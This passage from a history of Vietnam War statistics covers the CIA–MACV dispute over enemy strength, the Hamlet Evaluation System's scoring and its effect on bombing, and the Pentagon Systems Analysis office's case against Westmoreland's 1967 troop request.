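Abrams was right that it would have been wrong to conclude that the enemy had suddenly grown. The estimate was higher because the Americans had learned more about enemy forces, as the CIA explained in the November estimate. MACV could have told reporters this, but only by admitting that its earlier figures had been too low. Rostow warned Johnson that the press would seize on that admission.

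In September Helms and Wheeler sent Carver to Saigon with a team of analysts, including Adams, to settle the matter. On 10 September Carver cabled Helms that MACV was "stonewalling, obviously under orders". He had reached the "inescapable conclusion" that Westmoreland, encouraged by Komer, had in effect ordered that the total not exceed 300,000. The next day Komer lectured Carver for an hour on the need to say nothing that would detract from the image of progress. Davidson called MACV's figures a final offer.

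Two days later, Carver gave way and agreed to leave the militia out of the order of battle and to have the estimate describe the irregulars without giving a number. The figures below come from a background statement on Adams that Walsh (1975), a senior CIA official, sent to the agency's legislative counsel. The published figures differ from the Saigon agreement by no more than 1,000.

| Group | Draft estimate, August | MACV's position in Saigon | Published estimate, November |
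|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 121,000 | 119,000 | 118,000 |
| Administrative troops | 40,000–60,000 | 29,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000–100,000 | 65,000 | 70,000–90,000 |
| **Military force** | **221,000–281,000** | **213,000** | **223,000–248,000** |
| Political cadres | 90,000 | 85,000 | 75,000–85,000 |
| Irregulars | 120,000 | none given | none given |
| **All groups with a number** | **431,000–491,000** | **298,000** | **298,000–333,000** |

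Adams complained that the CIA had accepted the military's numbers. Walsh denied it, and he had a reasonable argument about the military force, since MACV had to raise its figures for guerrillas and administrative troops. But the main dispute was over the irregulars, and MACV got what it wanted on that issue.

Adams and Komer both said that Helms had ordered Carver to settle. Walsh wrote that no cable giving such an order existed, though Carver himself had vetted that statement. Ford found the record contradictory. Carver may not have needed an order, since Helms recalled in 1992 that Carver already knew his view, which was that they had to agree on some figures and that it "didn't mean a damn" which ones. Helms was also arguing with the military over the bombing of the North, and his biographer Thomas Powers thinks he did not want a second fight.

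### The November estimate

The agencies published the estimate on 13 November 1967. In it the CIA gave two reasons for leaving out the irregulars. First, they were "not offensive military forces", and adding together groups with such different tasks and skills would produce a misleading total. Second, the evidence was too poor to give a current number, although documents suggested a self-defence force of about 150,000 in early 1966. The drafters added that the whole Communist organisation was "of course considerably greater" than the military force.

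These warnings appeared only well into the text. In the conclusions at the front, the CIA gave only the figures for regulars and guerrillas and reported that enemy strength had declined over the past year. Even Ford, writing thirty years later, adds those two figures to get a total of 208,000 at most, which omits the administrative troops.

Adams had attacked the draft four days before publication. MACV's own September draft had put the self-defence forces at 100,000 and the secret branch at 20,000, so he saw "no analytical reason" to leave the numbers out. He also doubted the draft's figure of 70,000 to 90,000 guerrillas. Captured documents gave 170,000 to 180,000 for early 1966, and a fall from 170,000 would mean a loss of 47 to 59 percent. Over roughly the same period, the population under Viet Cong control had shrunk by only 31 percent. A proportional decline would have left about 117,000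 guerrillas, and Adams wanted the upper limit raised to at least 120,000. The CIA replied in the estimate that the documents almost certainly exaggerated the number, partly because the Communists sometimes counted other groups as guerrillas.

### What a larger total did to the crossover point

MACV put the enemy's net loss for 1967 at 20,600 men. At that rate, halving the enemy force would have taken almost seven years if MACV's starting total was right, and about twelve if the force was 500,000. The year's gross losses of 142,600 were half of MACV's starting total but only 29 percent of 500,000.

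The militia also affected the monthly gains and losses, since their dead went into the body count. The CIA conceded in the November estimate that some of the people it had left out "account for a part of the total Communist military losses". A consistent calculation has to treat the militia the same way throughout, and either way MACV's margin was fragile:

- If the militia are left out of enemy strength, their dead have to come out of the losses. Had they and others outside the order of battle made up 20,600 of the 142,600 losses, or one in seven, the force MACV was counting would not have shrunk at all.
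- If the militia are included, their recruits have to count as gains. MACV's figure of 3,500 recruits a month fell within the range in the draft estimate, 3,000 to 5,000, which covered only regular units and guerrillas. Had a militia of 120,000 taken in 20,600 new members over the year, about one for every six, the margin would again have disappeared.

Nobody knew how many militiamen had died that year or how many had joined.

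### The autumn campaign to show progress

The White House had been trying since the summer to rebuild public support for the war, and the smaller total helped. MACV announced that enemy strength had fallen from 285,000 to 242,000. The estimate stated that it did not attempt to reconstruct past strength, so it offered no earlier figure to support a drop of 43,000. A CIA officer who saw MACV's statement in advance called it "one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village".

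On 21 November Westmoreland told the National Press Club in Washington that he was "absolutely certain" the enemy was losing, and that the enemy could see his own strength steadily declining. If the August draft had survived, he would have had to explain an enemy total of at least 431,000, when three months earlier his headquarters had been telling reporters the total was 299,000.

Rostow also asked the CIA for a list of only favourable developments. Allen recalled that Helms sent the list with a note protesting that it was not a true picture of the war, and that Rostow removed the note before passing the list to Johnson.

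### Falsification or definition

Adams believed that MACV had deliberately falsified intelligence and that the CIA had gone along with it. He told Carver that Westmoreland's figures were "a monument of deceit". His best witnesses were from MACV. Hawkins and Major General Joseph McChristian, Davidson's predecessor, later testified that the limit of 300,000 was artificial. Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended the figures in Saigon, told Allen years afterwards that "of course" he had not believed them. But that admission is secondhand, and Graham told Congress in 1975 that every agency's estimate of enemy combat strength had been too high.

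The military argued that a part-time villager who dug bunkers was not comparable to a North Vietnamese infantryman, and that a commander could learn little from a total combining the two about the force he might meet in battle. Walsh added that an order of battle lists a unit only after troops have captured prisoners or enough documents from it. An estimate uses judgment to fill the gaps, so it comes out higher. R. Jack Smith, then head of the CIA's analytical branch, defended the compromise because he thought the evidence for the higher figure was "spongy".

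Adams answered that the militia's main job was to lay mines and booby traps. These caused about a third of American casualties in Vietnam, compared with roughly 3 percent in the Second World War. The CIA's Saigon station also objected that comparisons leaving out the Viet Cong's part-time civilians made the allies look relatively stronger than they were, because those civilians did much of the work that uniformed, full-time troops did in the allied armies.

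The military's definition was reasonable, and the CIA accepted it as a measure of the combat threat. But MACV stopped counting militia only when new evidence was about to raise the total, and it would not allow even a separate line for them in a secret document. The cables about the press, not the definition, explain both decisions. Adams's charge is weaker if it means that MACV deceived the president, because Rostow had warned Johnson about the danger of publishing a higher figure, and Helms told Johnson the day after the estimate came out that he had considered not issuing it.

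The Tet offensive, a wave of Communist attacks across South Vietnam that began on 30 January 1968, reopened the argument. MACV estimated that 77,000 enemy had taken part and that 38,600 had died. A CIA officer pointed out that if 1.5 men were wounded for each man killed, the casualties would exceed the number of attackers. In March a general briefing Johnson's outside advisers put the dead at 80,000 out of a force of 240,000. Arthur Goldberg, the ambassador to the United Nations, assumed three seriously wounded for each man killed, got 320,000 casualties, and asked whom the Americans were still fighting.

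These calculations proved that MACV's figures for enemy strength and enemy dead could not both be right, but not which was wrong, since an inflated body count would give the same result. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed the Saigon figures had been roughly correct. The CIA nevertheless went back to its higher numbers. In May Helms reported to the White House that the agency estimated enemy strength at 450,000 to 600,000, while the military estimated it at 280,000 to 330,000. The two sides never settled the difference.

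### Westmoreland's lawsuit and Ford's history

Adams left the CIA in 1973 and took his case to the public. CBS hired him as a consultant in 1980, according to Publishers Weekly's *War of Numbers*, a review of his memoir. In January 1982 the network broadcast *The Uncounted Enemy: A Vietnam Deception*. According to the University of Virginia School of Law's *General William Westmoreland Sues CBS for Documentary, The Uncounted Enemy*, the programme accused Westmoreland of imposing an "arbitrary ceiling" of 300,000 and leaving American forces unprepared for Tet. The Harvard Crimson's *The Trouble with Vietnam*, a review of the programme, quotes a March 1968 letter from the officer responsible for MACV's estimate to his wife: "We started with the answer, and plugged in all sorts of figures".

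Westmoreland sued for libel that September, asking for $120 million, and the trial opened in New York in October 1984. According to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Westmoreland v. CBS*, he faced long odds because he was a public figure. He had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the programme was false and that CBS had acted with actual malice, meaning that it knew the programme was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. He settled out of court in February 1985, so no jury decided whether the charge was true.

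Ford, who was serving abroad in 1967 and had no part in the dispute, finished his history for the CIA in 1997 with access to the agency's files. He concludes that political concerns kept MACV's estimates much too low and that the CIA's own senior officers gave in. His account gives less support to CBS's claim that the ceiling left the Americans unprepared for Tet. Most of the CIA's Vietnam analysts believed the higher totals, but in December 1967 almost all of those at headquarters rejected their Saigon station's warning that a nationwide offensive was coming.

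## The Hamlet Evaluation System

In the autumn of 1967 officials defended the war by citing the share of South Vietnam's people who lived in secure areas, along with figures for enemy strength. The population figure came from the Hamlet Evaluation System, a monthly computerized rating of almost every hamlet in the country. Hamlets are the small settlements that make up a Vietnamese village. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) studies the hamlet ratings together with the order of battle, the enemy-strength report used to measure attrition. The hamlet ratings measured pacification, the effort to bring the rural population under Saigon's protection and control.

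In the first version of the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, an American adviser graded each hamlet himself and a computer added up his grades. In the revised version, which planners used from 1970, the adviser answered factual questions and the computer worked out the grade.

### The adviser's letter grades

McNamara asked for the Hamlet Evaluation System, and the American mission in Saigon launched it in January 1967. Accounts differ on who designed it. Dell and Querubin's *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017) credits the CIA, which borrowed from a form the Marines already used. The National Archives' *Hamlet Evaluation System Files (HAMLA), 1967-1969* (2023) credits the Pentagon's program analysis office, as Enthoven's staff was later called. Feichtinger's *Computing Counterinsurgency* (2022) describes the system as a new type of data processing that joined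 a population database to a monthly survey, and says it was highly controversial at the time.

Every month the American adviser in each district filled in a worksheet for each hamlet. It had eighteen indicators, three under each of six headings: Viet Cong military activity, Viet Cong political activity, the hamlet's defences, government administration, health and education, and economic development. He graded each indicator from A (best) to E (worst). He also noted problems such as misconduct by friendly troops, Viet Cong taxation and the state of the road. Hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled went into a separate category, VC. South Vietnam had some 12,500 hamlets in about 220 districts with advisers, so the average adviser had more than fifty to grade.

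Advisers at province level reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where the computer combined the letters into one grade per hamlet and printed totals. Combining them lost information. Suppose A counts as 5 and E as 1. A hamlet with a new school but guerrillas in the lanes every night might score 2 on all nine security indicators and 4 on all nine development indicators. It would average 3, the same as a hamlet that scored 3 on everything.

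### Two-thirds of the population

Officials in Washington mostly saw a single percentage, the share of the population living in hamlets rated A, B or C, which were counted as "relatively secure." That share rose from about 62 percent in January 1967 to about 67 percent at the end of the year, and officials cited the increase as evidence of progress. The Tet offensive erased the gain within a month, reducing the share to about 60 percent.

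The share of hamlets counted as secure depended heavily on which grades officials included. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, sent interviewers to 106 hamlets in 1967. Advisers had rated 1 percent of them A, 43 percent B, 40 percent C and 17 percent D. Counting hamlets rated C or better as secure gives 83 percent, while counting only those rated A or B gives 44 percent. The researchers had picked districts for variety and avoided the most dangerous hamlets, so neither figure describes the whole country.

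The percentage was also a share of the population, not of hamlets. If a thousand villagers fled a D hamlet for a town that Saigon held, the secure share rose even though no hamlet had become safer. Some Americans saw this movement to towns as a way to win. Dell and Querubin quote the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1968 that "forced-draft urbanization" would take the country out of the stage in which a rural revolution could gather strength.

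### Outside tests of the ratings

By June 1967 MACV thought the system was ready for a field test and wanted someone with no stake in it to run the test. The Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool directed the project. American analysts questioned advisers in forty districts and promised them anonymity. Separately, teams of Saigon University students interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 28 of the districts, taking care not to appear part of the same study. The analysts turned the interviews into grades on the system's scale and compared them with the advisers' grades.

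They measured agreement with correlation coefficients, which are 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Advisers' ratings compared with | All factors | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers' answers | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs' answers | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts' own ratings | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for districts and larger areas, and that the security ratings were highly reliable. That is a generous reading of a correlation of 0.53, which means that one set of ratings accounts for about 28 percent of the variation in the other. Their reading had some justification, because the interview ratings also contained errors, which lower any measure of agreement. Leaving out the worst hamlets narrowed the range of grades, which probably lowered the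 correlation further. But hamlet chiefs were officials whom an adviser might have consulted for his own ratings, so their agreement with him was weaker evidence of reliability. The villagers, whose security the system was supposed to measure, hardly agreed with the advisers. However, the students could ask them about only 16 of the system's 35 topics, and villagers in a war zone had reason to be careful with strangers.

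The researchers also wrote that advisers were "not inflating their ratings", because grades did not drift upward over an adviser's tour. This test would miss an adviser who started too high and stayed there, and their own comparison with other sources suggests that many did. Advisers were substantially more optimistic than the other sources about development, though no more optimistic about security. Pool and colleagues did not know why the development ratings were less reliable, and recommended close studies of five or six hamlets and their advisers to find out. They also recommended more training in economic and political matters.

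They still took the danger of pressure seriously. They advised superiors to ask for accuracy without seeming to ask for progress, to reward candour in efficiency reports, and not to make advisers justify a change of grade. They also wanted advisers to put an asterisk beside any grade they had changed only because they had learned more about the hamlet. Without the asterisk, readers in Saigon could not tell whether a higher grade meant that the hamlet was better protected or that the adviser knew more about it. Advisers changed most grades at the beginning and middle of their tours, so some of the monthly movement in grades may simply have followed the rotation of American officers.

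Some advisers had too many hamlets to rate and too little transport to visit them, and the researchers recommended larger print on the worksheet. Ratings were more reliable where the adviser knew some Vietnamese or had a civilian colleague. David Donovan, a former officer, later wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers passed the job to subordinates, did it hastily and raised the scores over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin accept that advisers probably often rushed the ratings, but they doubt that inflation was common, at least in later years, because scores tended to fall between 1970 and 1972.

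RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* examined how much separate information the indicators carried. It found that two underlying factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 percent of the variation the indicators shared. An adviser who gave a hamlet a good mark on one security item usually gave it good marks on the others. The statistics could mean that hamlets really differed in only two ways, or that advisers formed two general impressions and filled in the boxes to match.

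Later research suggests that the data had some value. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a reanalysis by political scientists, found that killings of civilians varied with how firmly each side controlled the territory, as theories of civil war predict. Ratings unrelated to conditions on the ground would probably not have produced that pattern.

### The revised scoring rule

Two studies in 1968 showed that the advisers' impressions did not always match actual conditions, and the government hired a defense consulting firm to design a more objective system. From July 1969, advisers and their South Vietnamese counterparts answered 169 questions on security, politics and the economy, some monthly and most quarterly. Computer programs, rather than the advisers, then determined the grades. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, a set of notes on the system's manuals, lists these programs, including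 two named "Bayesian Score" and "Bayesian Merge".

The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and gave each group a sub-score between 1 and 5. It started with equal probabilities that a hamlet belonged to each of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It then applied Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence. The calculation required the probability of each answer for a hamlet in each class.

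The hamlet in this example and the probabilities below are invented. The sub-score has only two questions. The adviser answers "no" when asked whether the Viet Cong attacked last month and "sometimes" when asked whether armed Viet Cong enter at night.

| Class | Points | Chance of "no" | Chance of "sometimes" | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 11.7% |
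| B | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 41.6% |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 32.5% |
| D | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 11.7% |
| E | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.6% |

The revised probability is each product divided by their total, 0.77. The computer weights the points by these probabilities:

(5 × 0.117) + (4 × 0.416) + (3 × 0.325) + (2 × 0.117) + (1 × 0.026) = 3.48

It then rounds to the nearest whole number, so the sub-score is 3, a C, even though B is the most probable class. If the designers had set the chance of "sometimes" in an A hamlet at 0.12 instead of 0.10, the result would have been 3.52, which rounds to 4, a B.

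The real probabilities were too imprecise to be relied on that heavily. The designers got them by mailing field officers a survey that began "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely. The designers threw out those more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest.

The computer next used fixed tables to combine the rounded sub-scores, two or three at a time. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) describes the sequence. One of the 19 sub-scores was used twice, making 20 inputs. The computer combined 18 of these into six scores, on matters such as enemy forces and local government. It then combined those six and the other two inputs into a military, a political and a socio-economic score, and a last table turned these three into one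 whole number from 1 to 5.

The two-way table averaged its inputs and rounded down. If the invented hamlet's next sub-score is 4, the table combines 3 and 4 into 3. With the slightly different probability, it would have combined 4 and 4 into 4. Rounding down could also lower a hamlet by a full grade even when no score was borderline. Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3 average exactly 4, but combining them in pairs gives 4 and 3, which then combine into 3. The three-way tables did not weight their inputs equally, so a difference in a sub-score might disappear before the final grade. If it survived, the invented hamlet would be a C instead of a B.

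Planners saw only the final whole number for each hamlet. The computer never printed or saved the decimals.

### Bombing on either side of a threshold

American and South Vietnamese corps commanders had quotas of air strikes to allocate, and according to Pentagon analysts, aircraft made over half of the attacks in South Vietnam without real-time intelligence. Before 1968 planners had to answer detailed questions for each sortie, but the military simplified this process as the air war grew. Hamlet security became one of the factors planners considered each week, along with the position of friendly battalions, enemy movements and the region's goals.

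The economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin saw that the rounding had created something close to an experiment. Bombed hamlets usually had more insurgents to begin with, so comparing them with unbombed ones reveals little about the effects of bombing. But a hamlet with a sub-score of 4.49 was practically the same as one with 4.50, and the planners received different grades for them. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington and the advisers' answers on magnetic tapes, which survived because lawyers had subpoenaed them in a case against IBM. They used the tables and answers to recalculate the lost decimals, and their results, when rounded, matched every score on the tapes.

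The approximate chance that aircraft or artillery would strike near a hamlet's homes in a given month changed at three of the four boundaries:

| Boundary | Just above | Just below | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| B and C | 25% | 30% | 46% |
| C and D | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| D and E | 55% | nearly 75% | 3% |

In the next quarter, the share of months with strikes was on average 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a score cutoff than for those just above it, against an average of 28 percent. The gap persisted until the Americans withdrew. Bombing worsened security, which lowered the next score and made more bombing likely.

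The hamlets on either side had previously suffered similar bombing, and Viet Cong attacks near them had followed similar trends since 1964. The 1969 scores, which the computer calculated in a trial but nobody distributed to planners, had no effect on bombing. The boundary between C and D offers another check, since neither bombing nor later security differed there.

Dell and Querubin used the gaps to estimate the effects of bombing between 1970 and the American withdrawal. The last column compares a hamlet with no strikes to one struck in 26 percent of months, the average.

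| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong extorted money from residents | 27% | +23 |
| Viet Cong attack in a month | 16% | +9 |
| Local government collected taxes | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |
| Children had access to a primary school | 88% | −16 |

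The guerrilla squad row matters most because squad members were local people, so an increase there means that villagers were joining, not just that outside units had moved in. Participation in non-Communist civic groups also fell, by 13 points. Dell and Querubin found little sign that people left for the cities, as Huntington's argument required. They think anger over civilian deaths was probably the main reason bombing backfired, since the economic damage appeared later and was less clear. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common strike aircraft, fell more than 447 feet from the target.

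The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. At the thresholds, bombing differed by only about 4 points over the whole period, so the estimates in the table scale that difference up roughly sixfold. The 95 percent confidence interval for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 points to 49. Most of the outcomes came from the same questionnaire that produced the score, and an adviser could have shaded his answers. But the probabilities were classified, so he could not easily have aimed for a particular side of a threshold. Opinion surveys and the armed forces' records also show worse security in bombed areas.

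The method measures only the effects of strikes that depended on the score. It leaves out important known targets, which planners would have bombed whatever the grade. Four-fifths of the sample lay near the two upper boundaries, so the evidence is mostly about fairly secure hamlets, and the questionnaire did not cover places under full Viet Cong control. The estimates do not separate artillery from bombing. The score could also have affected hamlets in other ways, but Dell and Querubin found no immediate difference in troop movements, naval attacks, militia or development teams. They also found few effects on neighbouring villages. These results do not establish what bombing achieved before 1970, against North Vietnam, or against large enemy units in the jungle.

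Another comparison in the same study is consistent with this result. Marines commanded the northernmost region of South Vietnam and the Army the region below it. The Marines put more effort into village security and aid, while the Army relied more on firepower. Hamlets just on the Marine side of the boundary suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks than those just on the Army side, and their residents had more favorable views of the Americans and of their own government. Other differences between the two services may explain part of the gap.

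### Rewriting the tables

Jia and colleagues asked whether statisticians at the time could have improved the scoring rule. They kept the 20 inputs and the order of combining them, and changed only the table entries. They judged each new rule by outcomes for security, the economy and civic life from January 1970 surveys.

A rule with better average results might still harm some places, so they added a limit. They estimated how likely each kind of region was to do worse under the new rule than under the old one, and averaged those risks. In symbols, they looked for the rule that

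maximises E[V], subject to E[R] ≤ ε

where V is the average outcome, R is the share of regions that would be worse off, and ε is the largest share they would accept, for example 10 percent.

The rules Jia and colleagues found gave less weight to military factors, especially enemy activity and presence, and more to social and economic ones. They rated most regions as more secure than the original system had, so planners using them would probably have bombed less. Jia and colleagues concluded that the original system was too pessimistic.

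This is weaker evidence than the threshold study. The old rule always gave the same score to the same inputs, so the researchers could not compare identical regions with different scores and had to use a statistical model to predict the effect of a different score. A bigger problem is that they studied the last quarter of 1969 and assumed that commanders were already acting on the scores. According to Dell and Querubin, planners did not receive any scores that year. If so, the outcomes of January 1970 can show only how regions with different scores already differed, not how planners' use of the scores affected them.

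The exercise also changes the rating's purpose from describing a hamlet to influencing how planners treat it. A hamlet with guerrillas nearby might do best with a B, because planners would then bomb it less, even if a C were more accurate. Officers who wanted to know which hamlets were dangerous would have needed a separate rating.

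## Systems Analysis against Westmoreland's troop request of 1967

In March 1967, Westmoreland asked Washington for more troops. A "minimum essential" force would add two and a third divisions, or about 84,000 people including support units. An "optimum" force would add four and two-thirds divisions, or about 200,000. The approved ceiling, Program 4, was about 470,000, so the larger request would have brought the total to more than 670,000. Enthoven's office spent the next six weeks preparing the case for the president to refuse both requests.

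### The request

Westmoreland sent his cable on 18 March. Two days later Johnson met the South Vietnamese leaders on Guam, where the military briefings were so optimistic that, according to the Pentagon Papers, officials could only conclude that any troop request would be small. In a paper written for the meeting, Systems Analysis saw no "great return" in sending more troops and raised the possibility of withdrawing up to 100,000 Americans if the fighting against the enemy's main units fell off sharply in 1968. The office had added to the optimism with another study, which found American and South Vietnamese battalions about equally effective at searching out the enemy after adjusting for their size.

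Westmoreland argued that the approved force had let him take the initiative but could not sustain operations on the scale "required to avoid an unreasonably protracted war". He worried most about the northern provinces, where several North Vietnamese divisions could cross the demilitarized zone, and he wanted a division for Quang Ngai, a coastal province where the enemy had operated almost undisturbed for years. The Joint Chiefs saw that this argument would not satisfy McNamara and asked for detail. MACV replied with lists of units and their tasks in each region. On 20 April the Chiefs recommended the minimum force and left the rest for later.

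Westmoreland also told officials that he thought the war might last five years with the approved force, three with 100,000 more men and two with 200,000 more. Neither he nor General Wheeler claimed that they needed the extra troops to avoid defeat.

Enthoven's staff received the request with "surprise and incredulity". They thought the arguments over Program 4 the previous autumn had made clear that MACV would have to fully justify any further troops. Westmoreland's goals had no quantities. He wanted infiltration "impeded", secure areas "expanded" and supply routes "secured", so nobody could check whether 84,000 people was the right number. The analysts wrote that his requirement came from "no known calculations", while their own calculations were at least reproducible.

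### Ten years at best

The analysts accepted the strategy of attrition and asked what more troops would do for it. American intelligence agencies thought the enemy could replace 3,265 men a week indefinitely. The analysts projected the enemy's weekly losses against each of the three forces at two rates, that of January to March 1967, the highest so far, and the 1966 average. The Pentagon Papers reproduce the projections. The margins and the last row below are calculated from them, using MACV's count of 287,000 enemy personnel that spring.

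| | Approved force | Minimum essential | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans in South Vietnam | 482,600 | 558,900 | 676,400 |
| Weekly enemy losses at the early-1967 peak rate | 3,188 | 3,404 | 3,696 |
| Compared with 3,265 replacements | −77 | +139 | +431 |
| Weekly enemy losses at the 1966 average rate | 2,121 | 2,265 | 2,460 |
| Compared with 3,265 replacements | −1,144 | −1,000 | −805 |
| Years to eliminate the enemy, at the peak rate | never | 40 | 13 |

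Even in the best case, the enemy force would shrink by only 431 men a week, or about 22,000 a year. The analysts said that eliminating it would take more than ten years. If the CIA was right that the enemy numbered 500,000, it would take about 22 years. At the 1966 rate, the optimum force would not reach the crossover point.

An extra 200,000 men would have increased the American force by about 40 percent, but the table projects a rise of only 16 percent in enemy losses. The same 200,000 men would have increased the combined American, South Vietnamese and other allied forces by roughly 16 percent, so the analysts apparently assumed that enemy losses would grow in proportion to the total allied force. Enthoven told McNamara that even this was generous. Between the first and last quarters of 1966, American forces grew by 23 percent and enemy losses by 13 percent.

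His memorandum appears to use the wrong figure for enemy losses. It estimates that the enemy would lose about 2,100 men a week against the enlarged force if the 1966 kill ratio returned, less than two-thirds of what it could replace. The office's table gives 2,460 for that case, about three-quarters of what the enemy could replace, and the lower figure is for the approved force. The conclusion is the same because the enemy could replace its losses in either case.

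The 1966 comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two quarters, and new units take time to become effective. Losses did jump in the first quarter of 1967, when, according to Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach, enemy losses rose 70 percent and American losses 90 percent. Systems Analysis attributed the jump to the enemy's decision to attack American forces more often. MACV estimated enemy losses for all of 1967 at 142,600, or about 2,740 a week, so the peak rate did not last, although MACV had changed its counting rules in the meantime.

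The replacement figure of 3,265 a week was uncertain. It measured the enemy's capacity to replace losses, not his actual replacements, and it may have relied on a recruitment estimate that was soon challenged. In September an intelligence study in Saigon supported halving MACV's assumption of 7,000 Viet Cong recruits a month. If the weekly figure included that assumption, the correction would lower it by about 800, to roughly 2,460. The enemy force would then shrink at the early-1967 loss rate even without American reinforcements, and would disappear in about seven and a half years, or four and a half with the optimum force. At the 1966 loss rate, the losses inflicted by the optimum force would only equal replacements. A planner could therefore have made a reasonable case for more troops using the early-1967 rate, but not using the 1966 rate.

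The ten-year figure is an estimate of the time needed to kill every enemy soldier, but Westmoreland expected to kill only enough of them to persuade Hanoi to stop. His two-year estimate depended on when Hanoi's leaders would give up, which he could not calculate any better than the planners of Rolling Thunder could.

### Who started the fighting

Enthoven's stronger argument was that the enemy controlled his own losses. The Viet Cong and North Vietnamese could reduce them by avoiding American battalions, just as the Americans could reduce their aircraft losses by avoiding Hanoi. The analysts thought the enemy could hold his losses to about 2,000 a week whatever the Americans did. If so, all the figures in the table were irrelevant, because they assumed that enemy losses depended on American strength.

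McNamara asked for more on this, and on 4 May Enthoven sent him a memorandum classifying 56 fights from 1966 that involved a platoon or more. The military historian S.L.A. Marshall and F.J. West had written detailed accounts of the fights for the services.

| How the fight began | Fights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 | 12.5% |
| Enemy attacked an American defensive perimeter | 17 | 30.4% |
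| Enemy ambushed or encircled a moving American unit | 13 | 23.2% |
| Moving American unit was surprised by a dug-in enemy | 7 | 12.5% |
| American commander knew where the enemy was dug in | 3 | 5.4% |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 | 8.9% |
| Chance meeting | 4 | 7.1% |

The enemy attacked in 37 of the 56 fights, or 66 percent. The share rises to 79 percent with the seven fights in which the enemy surprised the Americans from prepared positions, and to 84 percent with the three in which the Americans knew the enemy was there but he stayed to fight. Enthoven wrote that MACV had admitted to McNamara that the enemy could refuse to fight, yet the fact "has played no role in MACV's analysis". General William DePuy, then Westmoreland's operations chief, had said in October 1965 that the more often American operations succeeded, the less often the Viet Cong would stand and fight.

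The share of fights that the enemy started depends on how one classifies those in the middle of the table. In the seven surprises, American platoon and company commanders had often pushed forward after what looked like a few stragglers. The analysts thought some of the stragglers might have been a lure, but they were judging afterwards from other people's accounts. Three days earlier, Enthoven had told McNamara that over 80 percent of company-sized fights began with a well-organized enemy attack. The table supports a figure of 66 percent, though it also includes smaller fights.

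The 56 fights were also not a random sample. Writers who record battles in detail are likely to choose dramatic ones, such as ambushes, over minor ones, such as an American patrol shooting two men on a path. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points either side of 66 percent.

The office checked its result against two other sources. One, an Army study of different battles from late 1965 and early 1966, found that the enemy had started 88 percent of the fights, 46 percent of them as ambushes, and that 63 percent of the enemy infantry the Americans shot at were in trenches or bunkers. The Army study is probably the best evidence the analysts had, because the Army had no incentive to make Westmoreland's strategy look hopeless.

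The second source was commanders' reports on 77 operations. They listed 9,458 enemy casualties, but their narratives accounted for only 38 percent of them. The analysts could assign 3,215 casualties to one side's initiative, and 1,982 of these, or 62 percent, occurred when the enemy had sought the fight. Fights the enemy sought would account for 21 percent of all listed casualties if he had sought none of the unexplained fights, and 83 percent if he had sought all of them. The reports were consistent with the other evidence but too incomplete to test it.

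Later in May the office printed the study in its monthly *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*, so Westmoreland's staff and the report's other recipients could read the case against his strategy. The analysts wrote that the enemy "usually was badly beaten" when he chose to fight, and might therefore choose to fight less. They thought better American tactics could raise his losses, but attrition could not succeed if he avoided battle and the tactics stayed the same.

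### The follow-up and the Army's reply

In September 1968 the office tested the idea again with monthly nationwide figures from January 1966 to June 1968. The analysts reasoned that the side with the initiative should be able to change the casualty rate by changing how much it fought. Enemy deaths would rise and fall with allied operations if the Americans had the initiative, while deaths on both sides would follow enemy attacks if the enemy had it.

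According to Thayer's collection, enemy attacks accounted for 84 percent of the monthly variation in enemy deaths and 87 percent in American deaths. The number of large allied operations was almost unrelated to enemy deaths. In July 1968 enemy deaths fell sharply although allied operations were at a very high level. The analysts added that the enemy could go on for at least three more years at the loss rates of early 1968.

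The analysts called their findings tentative, and they had reason to. One allied measure, the number of days battalions spent on operations, accounted for 39 percent of the variation in enemy deaths, which hardly fits the summary's phrase "little or no relationship". The pattern also failed in the central highlands and the adjacent coast, where enemy attacks explained almost nothing about American deaths. The equation implied that an average small attack led to 30 enemy deaths, which seems high. The analysts suggested that many of those men had died in large allied operations at times when the enemy was attacking more everywhere, and they believed the enemy chose those times.

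The Army staff replied in the October issue, objecting first to the definition of initiative. A side that uses its initiative mainly to avoid combat, the staff wrote, is only trying to keep a presence on the battlefield. They took initiative to mean controlling the combat situation, and thought a better test would be which side could bring the other to decisive battle. The staff did not accept that the enemy's decisions to stand, or even to attack, were entirely voluntary.

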